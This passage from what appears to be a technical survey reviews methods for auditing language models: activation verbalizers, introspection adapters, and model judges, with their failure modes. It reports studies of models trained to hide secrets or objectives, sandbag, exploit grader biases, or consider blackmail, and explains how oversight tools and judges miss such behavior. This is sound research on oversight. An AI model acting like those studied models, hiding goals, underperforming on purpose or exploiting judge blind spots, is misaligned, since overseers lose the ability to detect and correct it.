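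Lindsey found that models can sometimes notice and correctly name an injected concept. Huang and colleagues put the success rate for Claude Opus 4 at around 20%. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness*, a follow-up by Macar, Yang and colleagues that Lindsey co-authored, reports moderate detection rates and no false reports across a range of prompts.

Suppose a model detects 20% of injections and never reports one falsely. In 100 trials with an injection and 100 without, it would make 20 reports, all correct, and 180 denials, 80 of them wrong, so an auditor could trust a report but would learn little from a denial.

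*Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic* (Lederman and Mahowald, 2026) repeated the test on large open models and found that they could also detect an injection when they could not reliably identify the injected concept. Their wrong guesses tended to be common, concrete words such as "apple", and came sooner than correct guesses. These models may be detecting a disturbance in their processing rather than reading the concept. That could be useful as an alarm, but an auditor usually needs to know what the concept is.

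### What counts as privileged access

Researchers disagree about whether models have privileged access to themselves, partly because they define it differently. *Introspection Adapters* (Shenoy, Yang and colleagues, 2026) describes an earlier definition as access to facts about oneself that cannot be derived from training data alone. *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?* (Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues, 2025) defines information as privileged if it is available from a model's internals but not by prompting the model. Li, Guo and colleagues say a model has privileged access if it learns to explain its own computations more accurately than other models do.

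Researchers trained several models to describe what makes a given direction in Llama-3.1-8B active. The score is the correlation, multiplied by 100, between the real activity and the activity that another model predicts from the description. On ordinary activations, Llama-3.1-8B scored 49.7 when explaining itself. Qwen3-8B scored 21.1, and the much larger Llama-3.1-70B scored 12.6.

Two other results suggest that this advantage comes from compatible activations, which closely related models can share. Llama-3-8B, a close relative of the target model with slightly different training, scored 49.3, almost the same as the target. The 70-billion-parameter model improved to 33.8 when the researchers first trained a layer to translate the smaller model's activations into its own format.

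The other tasks gave mixed results. When the researchers replaced part of a model's activations, each model predicted the effect on its own output better than the other model did. But in the experiment with hints, Qwen predicted Llama's results correctly 33.1% of the time, while Llama predicted its own correctly 18.2% of the time. Greater general ability can evidently outweigh any advantage a model gets from access to itself.

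### What verbalizers learn from

A verbalizer is a language model trained to describe activations in words. Its training signal determines which mistakes it is penalized for.

| Verbalizer | What training rewards | A false description it tolerates |
|---|---|---|
| Activation oracle | The known answer to a question about the text behind the activations | A plausible guess about something the training questions did not cover |
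| Natural language autoencoder | A description from which a second model can rebuild the activation | The wrong king from the right dynasty, if the rebuilt activation is still close |
| Predictive concept decoder | Correct predictions of later text and of the model's assumptions about a user | A wrong reason that leads to the right prediction |
| Model trained on interpretability results | The same result that another tool produced | The other tool's mistakes |

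In *Activation Oracles*, Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025) trained copies of a model, called oracles, on about a million examples. In some, the oracle answers questions about the instructions the model received, such as to talk like a pirate. In others, it answers yes-or-no questions about a text, or predicts up to 20 words or word fragments before or after the passage that produced the activations it is given. The correct answers come from the text or its existing labels, not from the model's own opinions.

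The oracle receives an activation v in place of a word. The researchers rescale v to the length of the oracle's own activation h at that position and add the two:

h′ = h + ‖h‖ × v/‖v‖

The oracle found the secret word in 21% of cases when tested on models trained to give clues to the word without saying it. The best earlier method that examines a model's internals found it in 4%.

Karvonen and colleagues acknowledge that their oracles often guess, because training does not teach them to express uncertainty. An oracle can also base its guess on the auditor's question. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) found that rewording a question could shift their own oracles' scores by about ten points. One of these oracles was asked about a response about electronic locks and invented a story about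 memorable brand names.

**Natural language autoencoders.** Fraser-Taliente and colleagues, at Anthropic, wanted a tool that could describe an activation without a question. They start with two copies of the model under study. The verbalizer reads an activation h and writes a description. The reconstructor sees only the description and produces ĥ, its estimate of the original activation. Reinforcement learning rewards the verbalizer when ĥ is close to h, while the reconstructor learns to make better estimates. With h̄ as the average activation, the quality measure is

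share explained = 1 − (average of ‖h − ĥ‖²) / (average of ‖h − h̄‖²)

Always guessing the average activation gives 0, and perfect reconstruction gives 1. The autoencoders for three Claude models reached 0.6 to 0.8.

A description can earn the reconstruction reward without being true or even readable, and some early runs produced garbled text. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore first trained both copies on summaries by Claude Opus 4.5, which they had asked to describe what a language model would be "thinking about" at the end of a passage. The verbalizer thus starts from one model's account of how language models process text, and they acknowledge that this introduces unknown biases.

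The researchers checked whether the two copies had developed a private code. Paraphrasing the descriptions, reordering their points or translating them into French made reconstruction only slightly worse, so most of the information is in the ordinary meaning of the words. But many details were false. Deleting true claims harmed reconstruction more than deleting false ones, though false claims related to the passage contributed more than unrelated false ones. The rate of false claims stayed roughly the same as training improved reconstruction. They advise reading the descriptions for general themes and trusting a claim more if it recurs at neighboring words.

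The researchers could check the descriptions' claims about the passage against its text, but they couldn't check claims about what the model was thinking this way. To study evaluation awareness, they changed conditions that should affect it. The descriptions mentioned an evaluation more often in tests than in real use, and more often after the researchers steered the model toward evaluation awareness. The descriptions tended to mention an evaluation less often when the test prompts were more realistic. On seven evaluations, more than 5% of transcripts had a description that mentioned an evaluation even though the model never mentioned being tested.

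These percentages count the transcripts where any of 50 sampled descriptions suggested awareness, so they do not measure how strongly the model suspected a test. If each description had an independent 1% chance of a false alarm, this rule would flag about 40% of transcripts with no awareness. The observed rate on ordinary coding sessions was 4%, so false alarms seem to be rarer than this example assumes. The method can also miss awareness. On a test of whether the model would resort to blackmail, it flagged fewer transcripts than the model's own remarks did. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues recommend using the measure only for comparisons.

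The method is more convincing when it leads to evidence outside the model. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in Russian, and the descriptions mentioned Russian long before the answer began. This led the researchers to look for faulty training data, and they found prompts translated into English whose answers were still in the original language.

**Predictive concept decoders.** In Huang and colleagues' method, an encoder reads the activations at each word and keeps only the 16 strongest of 32,768 concepts. A decoder, which receives only these concepts, first learns to predict how web texts continue, then to answer questions about what the model assumes about a user, such as whether the user is married.

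The labels for this second stage depend partly on the model's behavior. A conversation enters the training data only if the model's answers to several questions are consistent with the assumption. The decoder therefore gets no training examples of assumptions that never affect the model's answers.

Predicting behavior correctly does not guarantee the right explanation for it. When Llama refused 50 harmful requests, it usually cited the user's safety, but the decoder mentioned legal liability about half the time. A concept whose description mentions legal contexts was among the strongest in 48 cases. Huang and colleagues consider this independent support because a separate process wrote the concept descriptions. But the decoder bases its answer on those same concepts, so some agreement is expected. The description also mentions full stops, which could explain why the concept was active so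 often.

Another of the decoder's explanations has better evidence. Llama often ranks 9.11 above 9.9, and the decoder sometimes mentioned dates when asked what the model was considering. Earlier research had shown that suppressing neurons related to dates corrects this error.

**Models trained on interpretability results.** Li, Guo and colleagues trained models to describe directions, using descriptions written by an automated tool as labels. These labels contain errors, and Llama's descriptions of its own features scored slightly higher than the labels did (45.1 vs. 43.3). The model probably failed to learn some of the errors, as with a probe trained on randomly wrong answers. The researchers examined 100 descriptions that a judge had given the lowest score and attributed only 27% to real failures by the model. Faulty labels were among the main causes of the rest.

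The labels for the experiments with hints and replaced activations are more reliable because they record what happened when the researchers changed something and reran the model, as Hong and colleagues' labels do.

### An oracle that could not read a hidden word

*When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* (Bersia and Gaintseva, 2026) found that training an oracle on a model's own activations can make it worse at reading that model. An auditor might train an oracle this way when a model may be hiding something, expecting the oracle to become a specialist.

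They fine-tuned copies of Qwen3-8B to hide one of five words: leaf, moon, wave, flag or book. Cooperative versions gave clues without saying the word, while strict versions refused to reveal it. They trained each version on two mixtures of data, which made 20 models. They then trained a separate oracle on each model's activations, using the same recipe each time, and a base oracle on the original Qwen's activations.

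The table shows how often the oracles recovered the hidden word from cooperative models trained only on the word game.

| Source of the oracle's training activations | Exact word | Word or a close associate |
|---|---|---|
| Original Qwen | 94% | 99% |
| A model hiding a different word | 71% | 86% |
| A model hiding the same word | 35% | 51% |

Training the oracle on any model with a secret made it worse, but training it on the one with the same secret made it worse by another 36 percentage points. The oracle's blind spot also appeared with other models. When a model hid both "leaf" and "moon", the oracle trained on "leaf" gave a low probability to "leaf" and a much higher one to "moon". Strict models were harder for every oracle, and the differences were smaller.

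The information was still there, since the base oracle could usually recover it and a probe could identify the hidden word from activations inside the failing oracles. When Bersia and Gaintseva removed the effect of the oracle's training from layers 18 to 23, the probability of the hidden word rose again. The failure therefore arose in how the oracle turned the information into an answer.

The oracle may have learned to ignore traces of the word because they were present throughout training but never helped it answer a question. Bersia and Gaintseva did not test this explanation. An auditor could not rely on low confidence as a warning, because the failing oracles were often confident in a wrong word. The researchers recognized the failure only because they had chosen the hidden words. They used one base model and five simple words, so the effect may not occur with other secrets.

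Fraser-Taliente and colleagues got a different result when they trained an autoencoder on a model with a hidden objective. The autoencoder's descriptions mentioned the objective, although its training texts did not. The difference may come from the training signal, since a reconstructor needs descriptions that include anything that substantially changes the activation. But descriptions from an autoencoder trained at a later layer did not mention the objective, so this signal does not guarantee success either.

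### Whether a description adds anything to the text

A verbalizer can seem to describe a model's internal states when it is only recovering the input text and answering from its own knowledge. Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues tested this in three steps.

The first experiment compared a trained verbalizer, which received activations, with an ordinary copy of the model, which received only the input text. Both answered questions about facts such as a country's currency or an athlete's sport. With Llama, both averaged 64%. With Ministral, the text-only model averaged 68% and the verbalizer 61%. An auditor could therefore have answered these questions about equally well without looking inside the model.

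Next, they trained another model to reconstruct the input from the activations and answered the questions from the reconstruction. This matched the verbalizer on several kinds of questions, so the activations contained enough of the input to explain the verbalizer's success on those questions.

In the third step, the researchers fine-tuned a target model on biographies of invented people. They then gave the verbalizer activations from prompts that did not state the answers and asked it about these people. When a person's attributes fitted the usual associations of their name, the verbalizer named the right country in 72% of cases. When the researchers shuffled the attributes among the people, this fell to 3%. With invented attributes, the verbalizer scored zero on every question.

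In the reverse experiment, the verbalizer had information about the invented people and the target did not. The verbalizer named the right favorite food 45% of the time, even though the target's activations could not have contained that fact. Each attribute had at most ten possible values, so some answers were probably correct by chance. Even so, a confident and correct description may come entirely from the verbalizer.

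Karvonen and colleagues responded with their own version of the shuffled test. The accuracy of their oracles for open models rose from about 5% before training to 14%, and an oracle for Claude Haiku 3.5 reached 35%. They argue that the scores are low partly because the target models may not have represented the facts robustly. These models answered open questions about the people correctly over 80% of the time but did little better than guessing on yes-or-no versions. An oracle can therefore extract some facts absent from the text, but an auditor could not rely on one that is wrong 65% to 86% of the time.

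The test also doesn't fully match the paper's definition of privileged information. The target models usually stated the invented facts when asked, so prompting could reveal them. The secret-keeping tests come closer, because those models try not to reveal the information. On two of the three, the oracles matched or outperformed the best prompting methods, but on the third, a prompt that began "The secret is" worked better than the oracles.

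Fraser-Taliente and colleagues concede that a language model with the full input would probably do well on their main benchmarks. Their autoencoders sometimes quote the input, but a description of under 500 words or word fragments cannot reproduce the longer passages used in training. In one experiment, a prompt offered Claude Opus 4.6 a reward for even numbers although the user wanted an odd one. The researchers replaced "reward" with "penalty" in a description, rebuilt the activation and used the difference to steer the model, which then chose odd numbers more often. This suggests the description captured something the model was using, though the behavior depended on small details of the setup and did not seem to occur through Anthropic's public interface.

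### Training models to report what they have learned

An introspection adapter is a small set of added weights that makes a model report on its general behavior instead of a single activation. Shenoy and colleagues fine-tuned hundreds of copies of a model, each with a known behavior, such as downplaying fire risks or adding errors when asked to fix spelling. They then trained one adapter across these copies to make each copy describe its own behavior. In a second stage of training, they used scores from a judge model to reward accurate reports over invented ones.

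The correct descriptions come from the experimenters who installed the behaviors, so they do not depend on what the models say about themselves. But they record what the training was meant to install, and some copies in one category never showed the intended behavior in testing. Leaving those copies out made no clear difference to the adapter.

Shenoy and colleagues applied the adapter to AuditBench, a set of 56 models with concerning behaviors that they had learned not to admit. An AI investigator included the right behavior among its ten guesses 59% of the time with the adapter and 53% with the next-best tool. Another model had been trained to exploit 52 supposed biases in its grader. It admitted 16 behaviors with the adapter and two without it. But even with the adapter, it never revealed that its goal was to get high scores from the grader.

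The training rewards a specific description of an unusual behavior, so the adapter tends to produce one even when the model has no unusual behavior. In a test for sandbagging, it described sandbagging in 33.0% of responses from two models that did it and in 15.8% of responses from similar models that did not. If one in ten models sandbagged and these rates held, about 19% of sandbagging reports would be correct. False reports were especially common on the original model, where the adapter often described behaviors from its training examples.

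Very small adapters also worked fairly well. Shenoy and colleagues take this as evidence that the models already contained the information and needed only a small change to report it. They do not claim that the adapters produce introspection in the strict sense.

Most harmful changes in practice are side effects that nobody installed, so no description of them exists in advance. Yoshida, Gomezjurado Gonzalez and colleagues (2026), in *Introspecting Alignment Shifts Beyond Behaviors Implanted Through Fine-Tuning*, measured such changes in 213 publicly available fine-tuned models. They gave each model and its original version 1,523 safety-related prompts, and a judge model scored every response from 1 to 5 for harmful compliance. For each of 13 categories, such as violence or cyberattacks, the change is

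Δ = (average score after fine-tuning) − (average score before)

A positive Δ means the model became more willing to help with harmful requests. Yoshida and colleagues turned these measurements into written descriptions and trained adapters to produce the descriptions. The adapters generalized to new models and new categories of harm, and they worked better when they processed the changes from fine-tuning separately from the original model's activations.

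These labels come from measured behavior, so they can contradict a model's description of itself. They also depend on the judge. If the judge fails to flag a type of harmful answer both before and after fine-tuning, Δ will be zero, and the adapter will learn to report no change.

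## Models that grade models

Yoshida and colleagues relied on a judge model to score harmful answers, as did many of the researchers in earlier sections. Auditors use judges because people cannot read hundreds of thousands of answers and no simple program can tell whether an open-ended answer is honest or harmful. They then treat the judge's verdicts as ground truth, even though the judge is also a language model and may make the same mistakes as the model it grades.

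### From prompt to score

A model-graded evaluation usually has four steps:

1. The audited model answers a set of prompts.
2. The judge receives each answer with a rubric, which describes what counts as good or bad, and sometimes with a reference answer.
3. The judge gives a verdict, such as "harmful" or a score from 1 to 5.
4. The auditor averages the verdicts.

*Agent-as-a-Judge* (2026) gives the third step as ŷ = J(x, C), where x is the answer, C is everything else the judge receives, and ŷ is the verdict. The formula does not include the correct verdict, y, so the auditor has to get y from another source to find out how good the judge is.

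*Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (2023) described two basic formats, in which a judge either scores answers one at a time or compares two and chooses the better one. Comparisons are more sensitive to small differences, but comparing every pair of models takes 45 comparisons for ten models and 4,950 for a hundred. Single scores avoid this growth but tend to shift when the auditor changes the judge. Developers also use verdicts as rewards and to filter training data, so a judge's errors end up in the next model.

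Circularity is most direct when a model grades its own answers, as in the P(True) method of Kadavath and colleagues. It is harder to notice in other cases. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026) measures a judge's agreement with the "ground truth" on 54 code-quality cases. Human experts scored only 15, and a model calibrated on the experts' scores labeled the other 39. The agreement figure therefore mostly shows how well one model matches another.

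A model used as a judge can favor an answer because it wrote that answer, which researchers call self-preference. It can also overlook a mistake because it would have made the same one. Using a different model as the judge removes self-preference, but that model may still overlook the same mistakes.

### Does a judge favor its own text?

Panickssery, Bowman and Feng (2024) reported early evidence of self-preference in *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations*. They had GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 summarize 2,000 news articles. Each model then compared its own summary with one by a person or another model, without being told who wrote which. The researchers showed every pair in both orders and averaged the results, because the judges often changed their choice when the order changed. GPT-4 did so in 25% of cases and Llama 2 in 89%.

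The researchers could detect self-preference without asking people which summaries were better. Suppose GPT-4 gives its own summary a 60% chance of being better than GPT-3.5's, and GPT-3.5 also gives its own summary 60%. If the two models agreed about the quality of the summaries, these probabilities would add up to 100%, so a total of 120% means that at least one model favors its own summary. The total exceeded 100% for each pair of models.

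GPT-4 could also recognize its own summaries with 73.5% accuracy. When Panickssery and colleagues fine-tuned models to get better or worse at this, self-preference rose and fell with recognition. They treat this as evidence, but not proof, that recognition causes the preference.

A model may also prefer its own text because the text is better. *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?* (Chen, Wei and colleagues, 2025) separates this from bias by using math, factual questions and code, where answers can be checked. Eleven judges compared their own answers with those of seven other models, and the researchers looked at cases where exactly one of the two was correct. When Qwen2.5-72B preferred its own math solution, it was correct 96.6% of the time. But when its own solution was wrong, it still preferred that solution in 86% of cases.

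A strong model can usually prefer its own answer when it is wrong and still deserve most of its votes for itself, because it is seldom wrong. Suppose a judge compares its own answer with another in 1,000 cases. Its answer is right in 960, and it votes for itself in all of them. If it also votes for itself in 34 of the 40 cases where it is wrong, 960 of its 994 votes for itself are deserved, or 96.6%. An auditor who looks only at that figure would miss that the judge fails to catch 34 of its 40 mistakes. Chen and colleagues found that stronger models made fewer mistakes but preferred their own wrong answers more often.

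Even the 86% may have little to do with who wrote the answer. If a judge got a question wrong, it probably finds that question hard and might misjudge anyone's answer to it. Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, added the missing control. They replaced the judge's wrong answer with a wrong answer to the same question by another model, and measured

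self-preference = average of [s(own wrong answer) − s(another model's wrong answer)]

where s is the probability that the judge votes for an answer over the better alternative. On MMLU, the multiple-choice test, Llama-3.3-70B gave its own wrong answers an average probability of 65.4%. It gave other models' wrong answers 23.3 percentage points less, so only those 23.3 points count as self-preference.

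The researchers reran four earlier studies in this way, with a total of 37,448 comparisons. On average, 89.6% of the measured self-preference disappeared. It reversed on the news summaries. In one of the two collections of articles, GPT-4 assigned its own inferior summaries a probability 22.8 points lower than it assigned other models' inferior summaries. Some models still showed a clear self-preference, especially larger ones in the Qwen family.

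The two studies also differ on whether reasoning reduces self-preference. Chen and colleagues found that judges favored their own wrong answers less after writing out long reasoning. Roytburg and colleagues found that reasoning helped inconsistently once they applied their control, and that it seemed to increase self-preference in Qwen models.

The control subtracts anything a judge does equally for itself and for other models. This may remove too much, because some of those models could belong to the judge's own family. *Who Judges Matters* (2026) cites two studies in which judges favored their own model family, and one of them adjusted for answer quality. If a judge favors a related model's answer as much as its own, the subtraction hides both preferences.

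**Being told who the author is.** A model's writing style can reveal its authorship, so Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026) removed it from the test in *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges*. Ten recent models, including Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5, each made 30 selections of 20 items from a list of 200 ready-made story elements. The models then rated one another's selections from 1 to 7. A simple classifier could still identify which model had made a selection half of the time, compared with 10% by guessing.

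Seven of the ten judges rated their own selections higher, but the models with the largest preferences also tended to get high ratings from other judges. After adjusting for quality and each judge's strictness, the researchers found no self-preference among the eight judges whose ratings varied enough to be informative.

They then told the judges who had made each selection, sometimes falsely. Selections labeled "your own selection" averaged about 4.9, and those labeled as another language model's averaged 4.5. Whether the label was true made almost no difference. An auditor can usually avoid this bias by hiding the author's name. That is harder when a model reviews its own earlier steps in a conversation, because the format shows which steps were its own.

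*Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges* (2026) proposes measuring self-preference without human labels by comparing a judge's scores with those of other models. This costs little and can reveal a judge that gives its own outputs unusually high scores. But if all the models overrate the same flawed answers, the comparison will not reveal that shared bias.

### When judge and model make the same mistake

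For an auditor, it matters little whether a judge accepted a wrong answer out of self-preference or because it could not tell that the answer was wrong. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) introduced a measure of how similar two models' mistakes are, called CAPA and written κp. Two accurate models will agree on most questions simply because both are right, so the measure subtracts the agreement that their accuracy already explains:

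κp = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

For questions with k options, and two models with accuracies a₁ and a₂ that make unrelated errors,

expected agreement = a₁a₂ + (1 − a₁)(1 − a₂)/(k − 1)

The first term covers questions that both models get right, and the second covers questions where both happen to pick the same wrong option. The full version uses the probabilities the models give every option. A value of 0 means the models agree no more than their accuracy predicts, and 1 means they always agree.

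Suppose the audited model and the judge both answer 80 of 100 four-option questions correctly. The table shows made-up numbers for how their answers overlap.

| | Judge answers correctly | Judge picks the same wrong option | Judge is wrong in another way |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model is right (80) | 76 | – | 4 |
| Model is wrong (20) | 4 | 12 | 4 |

The judge and the model it grades give the same answer to 88 questions. The expected agreement is 0.64 + 0.04/3, or about 65%, so κp is (0.88 − 0.653)/(1 − 0.653) = 0.65. If the judge grades by comparing each answer with its own, it will accept the 12 wrong answers it shares and catch only eight of the model's 20 errors. If their errors were unrelated, it would share only one or two of the 20 and catch more than 90%. The judge answers the questions equally well in both cases, so its score on a knowledge test does not show how well it will grade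 a particular model.

The 2025 paper found that judges gave higher scores to models whose mistakes resembled their own. It also found that models' mistakes are becoming more similar as models become more capable, and that training models to follow instructions strengthens this trend. If it continues, judges will become worse at catching the errors that more capable models still make.

Adding judges helps only if their errors differ. Five judges that are each right 90% of the time and err independently will produce a correct majority 99% of the time. If all five make the same errors, the majority is right only 90% of the time. These five will also agree on every answer, so an auditor who uses agreement as a sign of quality will trust them more than the more accurate independent panel.

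*An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (2026) compared models' descriptions of themselves with ratings of their behavior and found a bias shared by model judges. The judges' ratings tended to match the self-reports, but human ratings of the same behavior did not. A judge's agreement with a self-report may therefore not be independent confirmation, because the judge and the audited model may share the same assumptions about how such a model behaves. Using several judges or reversing the order of the answers does not remove a bias that all the judges have.

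The study could not trace this bias to features such as length or formatting. Length did affect the judges' ratings of wordiness, which had a correlation of 0.87 with an answer's actual length, compared with 0.44 for human ratings.

### Correcting for a judge's errors

An auditor who knows how often a judge errs can correct for it. Let π be the true share of bad outputs, s the share of bad outputs that the judge flags, and f the share of good outputs that it flags by mistake. The judge then flags a share r of all outputs:

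r = sπ + f(1 − π)

Solving for π gives

π = (r − f) / (s − f)

Suppose a judge flags 12% of outputs and wrongly flags 5% of good ones. If it catches 80% of bad outputs, the true rate of bad outputs is (0.12 − 0.05)/(0.80 − 0.05) = 9.3%. If it catches 40%, as the judge in the table does, the true rate is (0.12 − 0.05)/(0.40 − 0.05) = 20%. The auditor can't distinguish the two cases from the judge's verdicts alone, and needs examples with labels from another source.

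The auditor's choice of examples also matters, because the unflagged outputs distinguish the two cases much better than the flagged ones, which many auditors would check first. Out of 1,000 outputs, the judge flags 120, of which about 75 are bad in one case and 80 in the other. The 880 unflagged outputs contain about 19 bad ones in one case and 120 in the other, so a random sample of 100 of them would contain about two bad ones or about 14.

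The values of s and f may not carry over to another model. If the judge catches 80% of an unrelated model's mistakes but 40% of its sibling's, it could flag 12% of each model's outputs even though the sibling makes mistakes more than twice as often. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) notes that most evaluations either treat verdicts as ground truth or apply rough fixes such as combining several prompts. It instead builds s and f into the estimate and allows them to differ between kinds of output.

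### What a small trusted sample can do

A more general correction, called prediction-powered inference, does not require estimating s and f separately. Angelopoulos and colleagues introduced it in 2023. The judge grades all N outputs, and people label a random sample of n of them. The estimate is

π̂ = (judge's average on all N outputs) + (average of human label − judge's verdict on the n outputs)

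Suppose the judge flags 12% of 10,000 outputs. People label 400 of them and find that 19% are bad, while the judge flagged 11% of the same 400. The estimate is 12% + (19% − 11%) = 20%. The human labels alone would give 19%, but the formula adjusts for the slightly smaller share of flagged outputs in the sample than in the whole set. On average the estimate is correct however bad the judge is, because the judge's errors affect both the 12% and the 11% and cancel when one is subtracted from the other.

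What a better judge improves is precision. A refined version gives the judge's verdicts a weight that depends on how informative they are. If verdicts are practically free, the number of human labels needed for a given precision shrinks by the factor

1 − ρ²

where ρ is the correlation between the judge's verdicts and the correct ones. For the judge that catches 80% of bad outputs in the example, ρ² is 0.45, so about 550 human labels do the work of 1,000. For the one that catches 40%, ρ² is 0.19, and the auditor still needs about 810.

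**A limit for judges at the frontier.** Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024) proved in *Limits to Scalable Evaluation at the Frontier* that if the judge is no more accurate than the model it grades, no method of removing the judge's bias can reduce the number of ground-truth labels needed by more than half.

The reason is easiest to see by trying to build the best possible judge under this condition. Suppose a model answers a small share e of questions wrongly, and the judge's verdicts are wrong equally often. The judge does best if it catches every wrong answer and makes all its errors by flagging good ones. It then flags a share 2e of the answers, and

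ρ² = (1 − 2e) / (2(1 − e))

This is 0.44 when the model is wrong 10% of the time and 0.49 when it is wrong 1% of the time, and it never reaches one half. Most judges will do worse. If the model is wrong 10% of the time and the judge's errors are split equally between missed mistakes and false flags, ρ² is only 0.20. A judge that never flags anything is also right 90% of the time at that error rate, but it saves no labels.

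The theorem assumes that each answer is either right or wrong, and that the auditor's labels are correct and come from a random sample of the same answers. The judge's accuracy is the share of its verdicts that are right, and the model's accuracy is the share of its answers that are right. The bound does not apply to a judge that is reliably wrong, since the auditor could reverse its verdicts.

A judge can exceed the limit if it is more accurate than the model. This is often possible when a strong model grades a weaker one, or when an answer is easier to check than to produce. The theorem is most restrictive for the newest models, which have no stronger model to grade them. Even for these models, the theorem limits only how many labels an auditor can save, so a small trusted sample still removes the bias.

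Rare behavior is a harder problem in practice. If one output in 1,000 is bad, a random sample of 400 contains no bad outputs about two times in three. The auditor then learns little about how many bad outputs the judge misses, and would have to find or construct examples another way.

### When the correct verdict is hard to establish

A trusted sample requires people who know the right answer. When such people are available, the auditor can also give their answer to the judge. Krumdick and colleagues tested this in *No Free Labels* (2025), using 1,200 model responses that people had marked correct or incorrect. Judges graded much better on questions they could answer themselves, so high average agreement with people hid poor performance on the questions they could not answer, where an auditor most needs help.

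Their remedy was to give the judge a correct reference answer written by a person. The quality of the reference mattered more than the strength of the judge. Qwen 2.5 7B, a small model, agreed better with people with good human references than GPT-4o did with references written by a model. In the example with 100 questions, an answer key would let the judge catch the 12 wrong answers it shares with the audited model, because it would compare the model's answers with the key instead of its own answers. A reference written by the judge would contain the same 12 mistakes.

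Some questions have no reference answer, such as which of two proposals for AI safety research is better. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tests whether models can answer this question, using the preferences of experienced researchers as ground truth. The best model, Claude Fable 5, agreed with these preferences on 60% of 92 pairs, compared with an estimated 77% for human researchers.

Ten of the researchers who supplied the labels rated 135 proposals written by Claude Opus 4.6, with four people rating each one. At first, their preferences matched those of other raters only 53% of the time. Baig and colleagues then had pairs of raters discuss their disagreements and revise their scores. Some disagreements came from misreading a proposal, and others from different expectations about whether a technique would work.

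After the discussions, agreement rose to 68% for judgments in which a rater reported strong confidence. Baig and colleagues kept only pairs in which one confident rater had scored the two proposals at least two points apart on a five-point scale. Raters from a separate discussion group agreed with these labels 77% of the time.

The filtering gives cleaner labels, but it also narrows what the benchmark measures. The 77% applies to pairs that at least one expert found clear, not to research proposals in general. A model may also have influenced which differences remained, because Opus 4.6 had graded the proposals in an earlier selection stage and removed those it rated weak. If the models under test grade proposals similarly, that stage had already removed the differences easiest for them to detect.

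Two biases explain some of the models' errors. Changing the order of the proposals shifted the models' stated probabilities by up to 25 percentage points. The models also gave too much weight to how well a proposal answered the question that had prompted it, despite instructions not to focus on this. When Baig and colleagues removed the question, accuracy rose by 17 points on the 18 pairs where both proposals answered the same question. Fable 5's accuracy also rose from 48% to 60% when it was allowed to reason for longer.

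A commenter on the LessWrong post about *TASTE* objected that neither the raters nor the model had a fair chance. The raters spent about ten minutes on each proposal, including the discussion, while Fable 5 used little text for its reasoning and apparently could not search the web. The benchmark also has only 92 pairs. Random guessing would usually score between 40% and 60%, so the best model was barely distinguishable from chance. Baig and colleagues found that every other frontier model they tested scored within the range expected from guessing.

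An auditor who replaces the experts with a judge therefore cannot expect the same verdicts. The experts could be wrong, so the disagreement does not show that models have poor judgment about research. Using the judge alongside the experts, through prediction-powered inference, would do little to reduce the number of human labels needed. A judge that is right 60% of the time on balanced pairs has a ρ² of about 0.04, so the auditor would need about 4% fewer labels.

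### Model-written labels for neurons and features

Judges also grade labels for parts of a model. A neuron is a single unit inside a network, and its activation rises on some inputs and not on others. A sparse autoencoder is a tool that breaks activations down into a larger number of features, few of which are active at once. A model can have hundreds of thousands of neurons and millions of features, so researchers have other models describe them. Feldhus and Kopf (2025), in *Interpreting Language Models Through Concept Descriptions*, survey the methods, most of which follow a procedure that Bills and colleagues published in 2023:

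1. Collect the passages on which the neuron is most active.
2. Show them to a language model, which writes a short description such as "legal clauses".
3. Give the description, without the neuron's activations, to a second model, called the simulator, and have it predict how active the neuron will be at each word of other passages.
4. Score the description by the correlation between the predicted and the real activations.

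The fourth step makes this less circular than many model-graded evaluations. The neuron's real activations are measured, so an error about the neuron that two models share will lead to bad predictions and a low score. When Bills and colleagues had GPT-4 describe all 307,200 neurons of GPT-2 XL, only about 1,000 descriptions scored 0.8 or more.

A low score is still ambiguous. The description may be wrong, the simulator may have applied a good description badly, or the neuron may respond to several unrelated things that no short phrase can cover. Feldhus and Kopf add that a high score can reflect the simulator's skill at spotting patterns rather than the quality of the description.

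A description can also score highly despite errors that the test passages do not expose. If a neuron responds to the word "hereby" and the passages contain that word only in contracts, the description "legal clauses" may predict its activations fairly well. An auditor could then conclude that the neuron detects legal content. Testing it on contracts without "hereby", and on other text that contains the word, would reveal the mistake. The choice of passages thus limits what any description can get right, just as unbalanced examples caused errors in the probes in earlier sections.

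Other scoring methods ask different questions:

| Method | What it compares | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Simulation | Predicted and real activations | Confusions that the test passages do not separate |
| Detection | A judge's guess about which passages activate the feature, and which really do | How strongly the feature responds |
| Similarity to a known concept | The description and a human label | Anything people have not labeled |
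| Steering | The predicted effect on the output and the real one | Side effects that nobody measures |
| Human rating | The description and the most active passages | What the feature does on other text |

Feldhus and Kopf consider steering the most rigorous of these methods because it tests whether the feature affects the model's output as the description predicts. Most automatic scores measure only whether the description fits the inputs.

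In 2025, Heap and colleagues trained sparse autoencoders on language models of up to seven billion parameters and had Llama-3.1-70B describe the resulting features. They then did the same with versions of the models with random weights, which had learned nothing from text. The feature descriptions for the random networks got scores similar to those for the trained networks.

The scores were correct. A feature in a random network can respond reliably to a particular word, and a description that names the word will predict the feature's activity. As with Hollowell's static embeddings, the words in the input are enough to produce a good score. Such a score is therefore no evidence that the network has learned the concept in the description, let alone that it uses it.

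A feature labeled "deception" therefore needs the same random-network control as a probe. Even a score well above that baseline shows only that the feature responds to text that a model would describe as deceptive. Most such text is about deception by characters or other people. To find out whether the feature is active when the audited model itself deceives, the auditor needs known cases of that model deceiving.

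## Testing detectors on models with a known hidden behavior

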